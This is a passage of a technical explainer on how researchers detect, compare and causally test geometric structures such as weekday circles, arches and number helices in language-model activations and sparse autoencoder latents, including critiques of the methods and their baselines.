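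The usual next step is PCA, but the largest variation may come from something other than the concept of interest. Engels and colleagues had this problem with Mistral 7B on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". On the token for the starting day, the days formed a circle in the top two components at many layers. On the last token, where the model prepares its answer, the top components showed no circle for the answer day. The researchers then used regression to predict each activation from the starting day and the duration, treated as separate categorical variables, and subtracted the prediction. When they applied PCA to the remainder, the answer days formed a clear circle.

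The subtraction leaves that circle intact because the prompts cover all 49 combinations of seven starting days and seven durations. For any one starting day, the seven durations give seven different answers, whose positions on the circle average to zero. Neither the starting day nor the duration alone therefore predicts anything about the answer's position. A balanced set of prompts lets a researcher remove what each known variable contributes by itself and see what the model computes from the variables together.

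To fit a circle instead of looking for one by eye, Engels and colleagues train a *circular probe*. They reduce each activation to its first five principal components, z, number the days a = 0 to 6, and find the 2-by-5 matrix P that minimises the sum over all prompts of

‖Pz − (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))‖²

The reduction to five components guards against overfitting. With thousands of coordinates and only 49 prompts, some P could fit almost any arrangement perfectly.

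Five components may still be too many for seven days. If the activations depended only on the day, they would form seven points. Relative to their average, any assignment of numbers to seven days is a mixture of six independent patterns, and five components capture five of them. Even if the model had placed the days at random, the probe would reproduce about five sixths of the variance of a circle. Testing on new prompts about the same seven days wouldn't expose this. A better check is to fit the probe to the days in other orders, of which there are 359 on a circle, and see whether the calendar order fits unusually well. (The main evidence of Engels and colleagues for the circle comes from interventions, not from the quality of this fit.)

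### Comparing candidate shapes

A good fit to a circle doesn't rule out that an arc or a line would fit equally well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, therefore treat the search for a shape as a choice between competing models. Each candidate shape is a rule for how far apart two labels should be. For dates, let y run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and let δ be the difference between two values of y. Two of the rules are:

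- Line: d = δ
- Circle: d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1

The two rules differ most for dates on either side of New Year. On the line, 31 December and 1 January are at the maximum distance of 1, while on the circle their distance is close to 0.

The method looks for a linear projection W, here into three dimensions, in which the distances between activations match the rule. It then measures the mismatch on activations that it did not use for fitting:

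S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

This quantity, called *stress*, is zero for a perfect match. Tiblias and colleagues compute it for seven candidates: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of clusters all equally far from one another. They argue that each standard tool has a built-in shape. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate labelled classes, does not use the order of the classes. Partial least squares, which Heinzerling and Inui used for birth years, finds only linear trends unless the researcher transforms the labels first.

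Their test prompts describe three people who do something on different dates and end with a question, such as who did it first. At the last token of the prompt, a circle fitted the dates best in almost every model they tried, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. When the prompt asked which person was born in a particular season, the same range of dates formed clusters. The shape therefore depends on the question and the token position, so results from one template don't show that dates lie on a circle in general.

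The method requires labels with a meaningful distance between them, and it can only test shapes that someone has proposed. The scores are also often close. For cities in Llama 3.2 3B, a sphere scored 2.29 and the next-best geometry 2.12, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. In the date experiments, Tiblias and colleagues had to repeat the cross-validation and resample the data 500 times to establish which geometry scored best for each task. Resampling can show that a difference is reliable even when it is small. They think a model might hold several geometries for the same concept at once.

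Two of their results are hard to interpret for other reasons. A logarithmic line was the best fit for durations from one day to four years, but the durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically, and the paper leaves open whether this spacing produced the result. The cluster rule is also at a disadvantage for concepts with many values, because at most four points can all be equally far apart in three dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions.

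As a control, they fitted the same kind of projection to shuffled labels. In one task, a flat surface that encodes both a starting date and a duration scored 2.17 in Llama 3.2 3B, against 0.47 with the labels shuffled. The control shows that the projection can't produce a good fit when the labels are random, but it doesn't help decide between two shapes that both fit.

### Clustering latents by direction

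If an SAE tiles a circle with many latents, as the sparsity argument predicts, neighbouring latents point in similar directions, and a chain of similar directions should run all the way round. Engels and colleagues use this to search for features that nobody has named in advance:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of the SAE.
2. Link similar directions to form a graph, and cut the graph into clusters.
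3. For each cluster, run the SAE on a large set of activations, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and decode. Discard any activation on which no latent in the cluster fires.
4. Apply PCA to these partial reconstructions. Inspect the plots, or score them with the separability and mixture indices defined earlier.

They first tried the method on artificial data in ten dimensions, where each point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. They trained an SAE with 64 latents and grouped the latents into two clusters. Each cluster contained exactly the latents for one plane, and the partial reconstructions almost exactly reproduced the circles.

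For GPT-2, they used an existing SAE with about 25,000 latents on layer 7 and divided the latents into 1,000 clusters by *spectral clustering*, which splits a graph into a chosen number of groups while keeping the total similarity across the cut links as low as possible. Spectral clustering proved difficult with the 65,536 latents of their SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B, so they linked each latent's direction to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected piece of the graph as a cluster.

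Under this rule, seven latents spaced evenly around a circle form one cluster. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, so they stay linked and form a ring. Latents two steps apart have a cosine of −0.22, but the ring still connects them. With five latents, neighbours have a cosine of only 0.31, which is too low to keep them linked, so they don't form a cluster. A component shared by all the directions, such as one for "this is a weekday", would raise every cosine and keep the five latents in one cluster.

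The threshold therefore matters. When Engels and colleagues varied it, a low value merged all the latents into one cluster, a high value put each latent in its own cluster, and a fairly wide range in between recovered the weekdays. Changing the number of neighbours made little difference.

They describe the resulting clusters as approximately orthogonal, but limiting the cosine between individual directions only loosely limits the overlap between the subspaces that the clusters span. For example, a direction with a cosine of 0.49 to each of two perpendicular directions in another cluster has a cosine of 0.69 to the direction halfway between them.

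### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues looked through about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters by eye. In three of them, the tokens lay in order around a circle: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century.

They then checked whether the indices would have picked out these clusters automatically. For each of the 1,000 clusters, they averaged each index over the four planes formed by principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. They ranked the clusters by separability index × (1 − mixture index), which is high for features that are hard to reduce.

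| Cluster | Rank by product of the indices | Rank by minimum position in two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 9 | 8 |
| Months | 28 | 105 |
| Years | 15 | 12 |

For the last column, they sorted the clusters once by each index and scored each cluster by the smaller of its two position numbers.

Under the product ranking, a researcher would have found all three circles by inspecting the top 30 clusters instead of all 500. The months fall to 105th place under the alternative, so the exact ranks depend on the formula and shouldn't carry much weight. The researchers had already found the circles by eye, so the ranking shows that the indices agree with human judgement on three cases, but not that they can discover features unaided. Most of the clusters ranked above the days have no such obvious interpretation.

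The circles appear in the second and third principal components. The first component is an intensity direction, and a point's position on it determines the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the overall shape is best thought of as a cone. This fits the idea that intensity is scaling, with each day on its own ray and weaker instances closer to the tip. But the SAE may be partly responsible for the shape. A partial reconstruction is a sum of non-negative multiples of similar directions, so it lands near the tip whenever the latents fire weakly.

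Discarding inputs on which the cluster is inactive also makes the plots look cleaner. In *Notes on Geometry Papers*, Sheridan Feucht points out that once only weekday inputs remain, the main difference between them is the weekday. A test on Mistral partly addresses this worry. When Engels and colleagues projected activations from their weekday arithmetic prompts onto the plane they had found by clustering, the days again formed a circle. The plane therefore captures something in the model's own activations, not only in the SAE's reconstructions.

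In Mistral, the clusters for days and months also contained intermediate values. Tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" lay between December and January. If the model represented weekdays with seven separate features, there would be no reason to expect "weekend" in that position.

### Why the search found so little

The Mistral search produced about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents each. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of them and found nothing else that was obviously interesting and irreducible. They are unsure why, but list four possible reasons: they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many such features.

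The design of the search makes the second and third reasons plausible. The scores measure two dimensions at a time, so a curve that winds through five dimensions would appear only as a series of two-dimensional projections. Averaging over four planes also lowers the score of a feature that has a clean circle in one plane and noise in the others. People inspecting the results can more easily recognise a familiar order, such as a calendar, than one that has no name.

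The clustering depends on the SAE having fragmented the feature. An SAE that used two perpendicular directions for a circle would represent the feature better, but the method would never group those directions because their cosine similarity is zero. Engels and colleagues suggest that future work combine cosine similarity with the overlap between the inputs on which two latents fire.

### Grouping latents by when they fire

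Bhalla and colleagues go further and don't use the latents' directions at all. They argue that latents belong to the same manifold when they work together, and that their directions may not show this. Latents that act as coordinate axes may be almost perpendicular, and latents that tile distant parts of a manifold may also have dissimilar directions. In both cases, their firing patterns depend on each other.

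Raw counts of how often two latents fire together are misleading. A latent that fires on nearly every token fires together with nearly every other latent. Two latents may also fire together because of a third. For example, a latent for oven temperatures and one for quantities of flour might both fire with a general latent for recipes without sharing a manifold.

To separate direct from indirect dependence, the researchers use the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets made of many small units that each point up or down. They reduce each latent i to a state sᵢ, which is +1 if the latent fires and −1 if it does not. The model gives each overall pattern s of firing and silence the probability

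p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The *field* hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires in general, so a latent that is nearly always on has a large field and may not have strong links to other latents. The *coupling* Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j affect each other's chances of firing when all other latents are held fixed.

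The formula implies that when latent j switches from silent to firing, the odds that latent i fires are multiplied by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). Suppose latent i fires on 1% of inputs when j is silent. With a coupling of 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so i fires on about 7% of inputs when j is active. With a coupling of −0.5, the odds fall by the same factor, and i fires on about 0.14%. A coupling of zero means that the two latents are independent given the states of all the others. In the recipe example, the temperature and flour latents' couplings to the recipe latent could account for the coincidence, leaving the coupling between temperatures and flour at zero. This works only if the SAE has a latent for the common cause.

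According to Bhalla and colleagues, the signs within a group reveal how the SAE represents the manifold:

| Representation | Size of the group | Couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | No larger than the ambient dimension | Mostly positive, since the latents fire together |
| Shattering | Much larger | Mostly negative, since one latent's region excludes another's |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed |

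The signs are less clear-cut for an SAE whose latents cannot have negative strengths. If it represents a circle with two axes and two latents per axis, the latents for opposite ends of an axis exclude each other, while latents on different axes often fire together. The couplings are then mixed even though the SAE uses only four latents to represent the circle.

Calculating the probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible pattern of firing, so the researchers instead use *pseudo-likelihood*, which fits the model by predicting each latent's state from the states of the others. They also regularise the couplings to limit overfitting, since a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. They then apply the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into communities with strong internal links, to the sizes of the couplings, ignoring their signs. Ignoring the signs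 is essential because the latents of a shattered manifold can be identified as a group by the way they exclude one another. Finally, they check each community with PCA and look for a few large components followed by a sharp drop, which a low-dimensional shape would produce.

### What co-activation recovered

In the benchmark with known manifolds, the communities reproduced the shapes of all eight types without labels. To test the idea on Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues selected the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds they had already found with templates (colours, days and temperature). They compared the nine latents using five measures: decoder cosine, the probability that one fires given that the other does, correlation between strengths, pointwise mutual information, and Ising couplings. A good measure should give high values within each set of three and low values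 between sets. Ising couplings and conditional firing probability separated the sets most clearly, while decoder cosine and correlation failed to separate them.

This is a very small test. Nine latents form 36 pairs, and only nine of those pairs are within a manifold. The three concepts are also so different that they should be easy to keep apart, whereas days and months would have been harder. The way the researchers chose the latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If they used the same greedy selection as for restricted R², each choice removed that latent's direction from what remained to be explained, which favours a next latent that points in a different direction. Decoder similarity can work when an SAE tiles a feature finely enough, as the earlier success with weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral shows.

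The result supports using firing patterns more strongly than it supports using the Ising model in particular. Conditional firing probability is much simpler to compute and did about as well on these nine latents, although a larger dictionary has many more indirect dependencies for the Ising model to remove.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the full search on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 64. Temperature, colour and political bias each formed a separate community with a coherent shape, and these communities matched manifolds the researchers already knew from labelled data. The search also found a manifold they had not looked for, which orders scientific text by how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is. They present it as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses. One could test this manifold with a template that varies only the stated measurement error, checking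 whether the activations move along the same curve.

### Latents that belong to more than one group

The main obstacle is *mixed selectivity*, where one latent responds to several things. For example, a latent might fire on both hot weather and the colour red. It would then be coupled to both temperature and colour latents, but the Louvain algorithm puts each latent in only one community. If it assigned the latent to colour, the temperature curve would have a gap at the hot end. With enough such latents, the algorithm could merge the two groups.

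The decade and last-digit latents for calendar years show how this could happen in real data. Two decade latents never fire on the same year, and neither do two last-digit latents, but a decade latent and a last-digit latent fire together on one year of that decade. If the last-digit latent also fired on prices or page numbers, it would link the timeline to those as well.

Mixed selectivity adds to the problem of dilution. Bhalla and colleagues expect clean communities when couplings within a group are mostly positive or mostly negative, but not when they are mixed, and the couplings they find in trained SAEs are mixed. This is why the pipeline needs the final PCA check. They call grouping latents after training a workaround, limited by the quality of the SAE's tiling. Goodfire also doesn't consider it the most efficient approach, and is developing architectures designed to find manifolds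 directly.

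## Checking where a circle or curve comes from

Ordinary text is enough to make a model arrange the weekdays in a ring. Neighbouring days appear in similar sentences, so a network that stores similar words close together will tend to form a ring, even if no later layer uses it. The ring alone therefore doesn't show that the model calculates with the calendar.

### From a table of similarities to a circle

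Suppose two weekdays have a similarity of 1 if they are the same day, 0.5 if they are neighbours and 0 otherwise, with Sunday and Monday counting as neighbours. In the 7-by-7 matrix S of these similarities, Monday's row is (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), and each later row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. A matrix with this pattern is *circulant*.

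To place the days in space so that their dot products equal these similarities, we need the eigenvectors of S. An eigenvector here is a list of seven numbers that only gets scaled by a constant, its eigenvalue, when multiplied by S. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for every day.

The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. Let the value on day j be vⱼ = cos(2πkj/7), where k is the number of cycles per week. Multiplying by S adds half of each neighbour's value:

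vⱼ + 0.5(vⱼ₋₁ + vⱼ₊₁) = (1 + cos(2πk/7)) · vⱼ

This follows from the identity cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b. The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs.

| Pattern over the week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Order of the days around the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | None | All at one point |
| One cycle | 1.62 (twice) | 65% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
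| Two cycles | 0.78 (twice) | 31% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| Three cycles | 0.10 (twice) | 4% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

PCA subtracts the mean first, which removes the constant pattern. The top two components are then the one-cycle pair, which places day j at a multiple of (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), so the days form a regular heptagon in calendar order. The same pair has the top two spots whenever similarity depends only on how many days apart two days are and shrinks as that number grows.

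The flat circle leaves out 35% of the variance, and that remainder has structure. Adding one of the two-cycle waves as a third coordinate bends the ring into a saddle. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B also vary along a third component, which earlier two-dimensional plots did not show.

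### Symmetry in real text

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that real text comes close to this pattern. They compare how often two words appear near each other, Pᵢⱼ, with how often they would do so by chance, PᵢPⱼ:

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

M is 0 for an unrelated pair of words, 0.67 for a pair that appears together twice as often as chance predicts, and −0.67 for a pair that appears together half as often as chance predicts. Word-vector training methods such as word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix.

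In 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, M for two months depends mostly on the interval between them and falls off roughly exponentially. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves M unchanged. From it they derive the whole curve, in which the wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²). Here σ measures how slowly similarity falls off, and slower waves have larger amplitudes. The predicted shapes match both the word vectors and the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. If the similarity of two states depends on the distance between them, the same reasoning gives a rough map of the United States.

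The shape is distorted where the symmetry breaks down. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has many articles. "May" sits off the month circle in the word vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades through the layers if the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes such geometry as the structure of the world, passed on through the traces it leaves in text. The kinks suggest that the geometry depends more on those traces than on the world itself, since time passed at the same rate during the wars as in other years.

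One experiment contradicted the simple form of the theory. Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and the circle still appeared in vectors of 1,000 dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" appears near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so these words fix the months' positions indirectly. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. A researcher therefore can't rule out a statistical origin just by showing that the words on the circle rarely occur together.

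The proofs cover only fixed word vectors. They also make the simplifying assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for Wikipedia, so the theory usually gets the relative sizes of the waves right but not their absolute size. For language models, the evidence for the theory is that the predicted shapes match the observed ones.

### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues relate distances on such a curve to distances between the values it represents. They assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity s lie √(2 − 2s) apart. When d is small, s ≈ 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative, so the vectors lie about √(−2g′(0)) · d apart. Adding up many of these small steps gives a length along the curve that is proportional to the distance between values,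 however the curve bends.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were too far apart for an even scale. When they measured time as log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation between the two kinds of distance reached 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The fit is close, but they chose this scale after an even one had failed, so it needs a test on another model.

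The two theories don't quite agree. Near zero, an exponential similarity falls in proportion to the distance d between two values, but Modell and colleagues' theory needs it to fall in proportion to d². With an exponential similarity, the vectors for two values lie about √d apart, so values four steps apart are only twice as far from each other as neighbours. Keeping only the slowest waves makes the curve smooth again, which may be why Modell and colleagues generally had to project onto a few components before the lengths agreed.

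### Circles that save space

The most direct evidence for a statistical origin comes from analyzing text without a neural network. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* represents each passage of a Wikipedia corpus as a list of zeros and ones showing which of 10,000 common words appear in it. PCA on just the columns for the 12 month names produces the circle.

The paper then trains a small autoencoder to compress these lists into 1,000 dimensions, and the same circle appears in its weights. Overlap between directions helps reconstruction here, whereas in the usual account of superposition it is noise that ReLU has to remove. "December" adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas", which tends to occur in the same passages, while the contributions of all 12 months together nearly cancel. Arranging words by co-occurrence also requires smaller weights, so weight decay, a common training penalty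 on large weights, encourages this arrangement.

If compression produces the circle, adding dimensions should remove it. In an artificial version with 12 cyclically correlated features, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it stored them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 it gave each its own perpendicular direction. In the Wikipedia autoencoder, the months also stopped forming a ring as the number of dimensions grew, while the Roman numerals were still in order. A large language model may have spare dimensions for common words, so compression may not be the reason it stores months in a ring.

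### Shapes that word pairs do not explain

Some networks trained on tasks that require coordinates form circles or maps even when the data has no correlations to copy. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another. It used each pair of cities only once, so no city appeared with its neighbours more often than with other cities, yet the learned vectors contained a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98. Networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like a clock, form circles under similar conditions.

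The paper proposes checking whether a shape matches the co-occurrences in the data. If it doesn't, the demands of the task are the more likely source. This check does little to identify the source for months in ordinary text, because both the co-occurrences of months and the arithmetic people do with them are cyclic.

A theory gives stronger evidence when it predicts an unusual shape in advance. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) predicted the fractal pattern in transformers trained on data from hidden Markov models. An ideal predictor of such a process tracks the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. This set of probabilities is its *belief state*.

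A made-up process with three hidden states, A, B and C, shows how the shape arises. Each state emits its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other letters 10% of the time. The process then stays in its state with probability 0.8 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.1. The predictor starts with a belief of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After the letter "a", Bayes' rule gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and allowing for a possible move gives (0.66, 0.17, 0.17). If "b" follows, the same two steps give about (0.31, 0.53, 0.15). Three beliefs are possible after one letter, nine after two and 27 after three. Plotted in a triangle, these beliefs build up a fractal, a pattern made of smaller and smaller copies of itself.

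Shai and colleagues calculated the fractal for their process, then looked for a linear projection of the final residual stream that reproduced it. They found a two-dimensional projection that closely resembled the prediction. PCA on a smooth ordering would not yield such a pattern. The fractal's fine detail is stronger evidence than its coarse outline, because the outline depends mainly on the last letter or two, which almost any network can pass along, while the detail requires combining a longer history in the right proportions. This shape also comes from the statistics of the data, but from those of whole sequences, and the transformer had to compute it.

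### Horseshoes

Quantities with two ends, such as ages, temperatures or years, have no reason to form a ring. PCA nevertheless tends to show them as an arch. Karkada and colleagues derive its form for exponential similarity. Let x run from −1 at one end to 1 at the other. If similarity falls off slowly over this range, the top two components approach multiples of

sin(πx/2) and cos(πx)

Since cos(πx) = 1 − 2 sin²(πx/2), the first coordinate determines the second, and the points lie on a parabola. The only variable is x, even though the second component looks like another one.

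Researchers in other fields have known about this pattern for decades, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses it in votes of the US House of Representatives and cites an ecological survey of Belgium in which the arch followed altitude.

The curve is in the activations themselves. PCA can't create it, because a straight line stays straight in any linear projection. Activations have to curve if similarity levels off as values get further apart. Suppose the activations for 1900 are about equally far from those for 1950 and 1999. The three years then can't be evenly spaced along a line in chronological order. So a curved temperature plot, such as the one from Llama 3.1 8B, gives no reason to think that the curve developed because it serves a purpose in the model.

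An arch whose ends come close together is also easy to mistake for a circle. Engels and colleagues grouped GPT-2's representations of the years of the 20th century with those of days and months, which are circular. But 1999 does not lead back to 1900. Modell and colleagues treat the same years as an interval, and the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts an open loop. Comparing the distance between the two ends with the distance between neighbouring points, using more than two components, can help show whether a curve closes.

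### Baselines and held-out values

Shuffling the labels shows how often chance would produce an equally tidy picture. If PCA has not used the labels, seven unrelated points fall in calendar order around their centre once in 360 times, and 12 months once in about 20 million. For weekdays, that is less reassuring than it sounds. Someone who looks at four planes in each of 32 layers has 128 chances, and would find an ordered ring about 30% of the time if the plots were independent. (Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower.)

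If the projection was fitted to labels, as a circular probe is, the researcher has to refit it after every shuffle. The shuffle should swap whole days, so that all the prompts about Monday receive the same new label. Shuffling labels prompt by prompt breaks up the clusters as well as their order, so the real labels would fit better than the shuffled ones even if the model didn't represent the days in calendar order.

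A network with the same architecture but random weights shows which patterns come from the input format. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar. For US states, the leading component of its activations picked out names made of two tokens, such as New York. Shared tokens could create patterns like these without any training. Nothing in the spelling of weekday names would make a random network place Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, so a weekday circle should pass this control easily. Word vectors trained on the same text are a more demanding baseline, because they show how much of the shape follows from how often pairs of words occur together.

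Held-out prompts with new wording test whether the shape depends on one template, while prompts with new values test whether the projection captures an ordering or only fits the values used to build it. Karkada and colleagues fitted linear probes to 60 years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on other years. The error on unseen years peaked at 60 components, where the probe fitted its training years almost perfectly. To test a supposed circle of months, a researcher could fit the projection to every month except December and check whether December lands between November and January.

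### Values between the known ones

Weekdays and months usually sit in tight clusters with nothing in between, so a plot of them can't distinguish a continuous circle from seven or 12 separate points. Engels and colleagues filled the gaps in a test on Mistral 7B, where "very early" and "very late" shifted each day towards its neighbours. They computed the plane from the weekday names alone, in layer 30, so the new phrases didn't affect it. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

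The observed shift depends on where the day lies on the circle, so adding a single "early" direction to every day could not produce it. That would move all seven points the same way across the plane, which is backwards along the circle on one side and forwards on the other.

A blend of two separate day features is still possible and would be hard to spot by eye, because a blend halfway between Monday and Tuesday would lie on the straight line joining them, at 90% of the circle's radius. The result doesn't show where the circle comes from either. People write about late Monday night and Tuesday morning in the same sentences, so word statistics could also put the phrase between the two days.

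### Origin and use

A circle that comes from statistics in the data is weaker evidence that the model computes with it, because the circle would be there anyway. GPT-2, for example, has clear circles for days and months, but when Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, it answered only 8 of 49 correctly, and 10 of 144 for months. Random guessing among the valid answers would get about 7 and 12. GPT-2 may still use the circles for something else, such as predicting which day a text will mention next. Engels and colleagues also cite work on a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 that had no causal role in the model's answers.

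But a model can still use a shape inherited from word statistics. Karkada and colleagues show that a linear readout can recover a year or a location from a few of the slow waves, so later layers may be able to use these waves as coordinates. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do far better than GPT-2 on the same calendar questions, and they could have learned to calculate with circles that first arose this way. To find out whether a model relies on the circle, researchers have to change an activation's position on it and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

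## Testing whether the model computes with the geometry

Unlike GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can answer many of the calendar questions described earlier, so Engels and colleagues could test whether these models use their circles of days and months to answer them. An answer counted as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the valid options. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. Both models had only trivial accuracy on plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so their ability with calendar words doesn't carry over to the general notation.

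### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues edited the activation on the token for the starting day and checked how the answer changed. Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the edit should make the model continue as if the day were Thursday. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the circular probe described earlier. The matrix W reduces an activation to its first five principal components, and the matrix P maps these to a point near the unit circle.
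2. Calculate the replacement point from the label "Thursday" alone. With Monday as day 0, Thursday is day 3, so the point is c = (cos(6π/7), sin(6π/7)) = (−0.90, 0.43).
3. Replace the activation with x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄). Here x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns a point in the plane back into five components. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts x̄ itself, which has too many coordinates. Its projection onto the plane is evidently what the authors meant.)
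4. Run the remaining layers and compare two logits, the scores that a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. Subtract the logit for Saturday, the new target, from the logit for Wednesday, the original answer. A negative result means that the target has overtaken the original.

Step 2 uses no activation from a prompt about Thursday, so "Thursday" can enter the model only as a position on the circle. Step 3 sets everything outside the plane to its average, because other parts of the activation may also encode "Monday" and later layers could use them. The edit doesn't change the duration "two", which is on a different token.

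Engels and colleagues ran 294 such edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months, at every layer, and compared them with three baselines. The first replaced the whole activation with the one from a prompt about the new day, which gives an upper bound. The second replaced only the first five principal components. The third replaced the whole activation with the average, which removes the original day without supplying a new one. In early layers, the circular edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with the new day's, and it usually worked better than replacing the five components. In both Mistral and Llama, the edits stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

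The circular edit's advantage over the five-principal-component edit is weaker evidence than it seems. The probe's plane lies inside the space of those five components, so it can't hold more information than they do. But the five-component edit leaves "Monday" intact in the thousands of other dimensions, while the circular edit removes it by averaging those dimensions. A fairer baseline would insert all five components and average the rest.

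The probe also had the advantage of being fitted to the task's own prompts. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents, a search that made no use of the arithmetic task. In layer 8 of Mistral, this gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe. Both edits made the target overtake the original answer. (The ratio of the two numbers isn't a share of the behaviour explained, since the difference before any edit isn't zero.)

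The SAE plane also transferred better between layers. When the researchers applied the layer 8 probes to layer 6, the ordinary probe's result rose to 0.029, so it no longer favoured the target, while the SAE plane still gave −2.32. They suggest that the SAE may have found a "truer", or at least more robust, feature. The plane's success on a task that wasn't used to find it is encouraging, though they tested this on only one SAE.

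Next, they moved the replacement point off the circle. They tried 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2 on layer 5 of Mistral, and recorded the top answer for each point. The answers formed wedges around the centre, which suggests that the angle encodes the day. If the model read a single coordinate, the answers would form parallel strips across the plane.

A model could also produce wedges without calculating with angles. Suppose a later layer has seven detectors, one for each day, and each takes a dot product with its own direction in the plane. For a point at radius r and angle θ, the detector for the day at angle θ_d returns r cos(θ − θ_d). The detector for the day closest in angle always returns the largest value, whatever the radius. These detectors would produce the same wedges without using the order of the week, so the sweep shows only that the model uses both coordinates.

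### Adding numbers on a helix

A successful edit to the starting day is also weak evidence of how a model combines the day with a duration. Researchers have traced more of the calculation for ordinary addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three language models all 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

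In these models, the activation for a number a is roughly a fixed matrix multiplied by the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry grows steadily with a, and the others place a on four circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix, because one circle plus a line gives an ordinary helix. One of the nine entries, the sine for T = 2, is zero for every whole number.

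Numbers represented as points on a circle can be added by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 6 lies at 216° and 8 at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. An earlier study of small transformers trained on modular addition called this procedure the Clock algorithm.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the right one. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer, averaging over 100 pairs of sums that the model could solve. The table gives the result for each replacement at its best layer.

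| Replacement for the number's activation | Rise in logit | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
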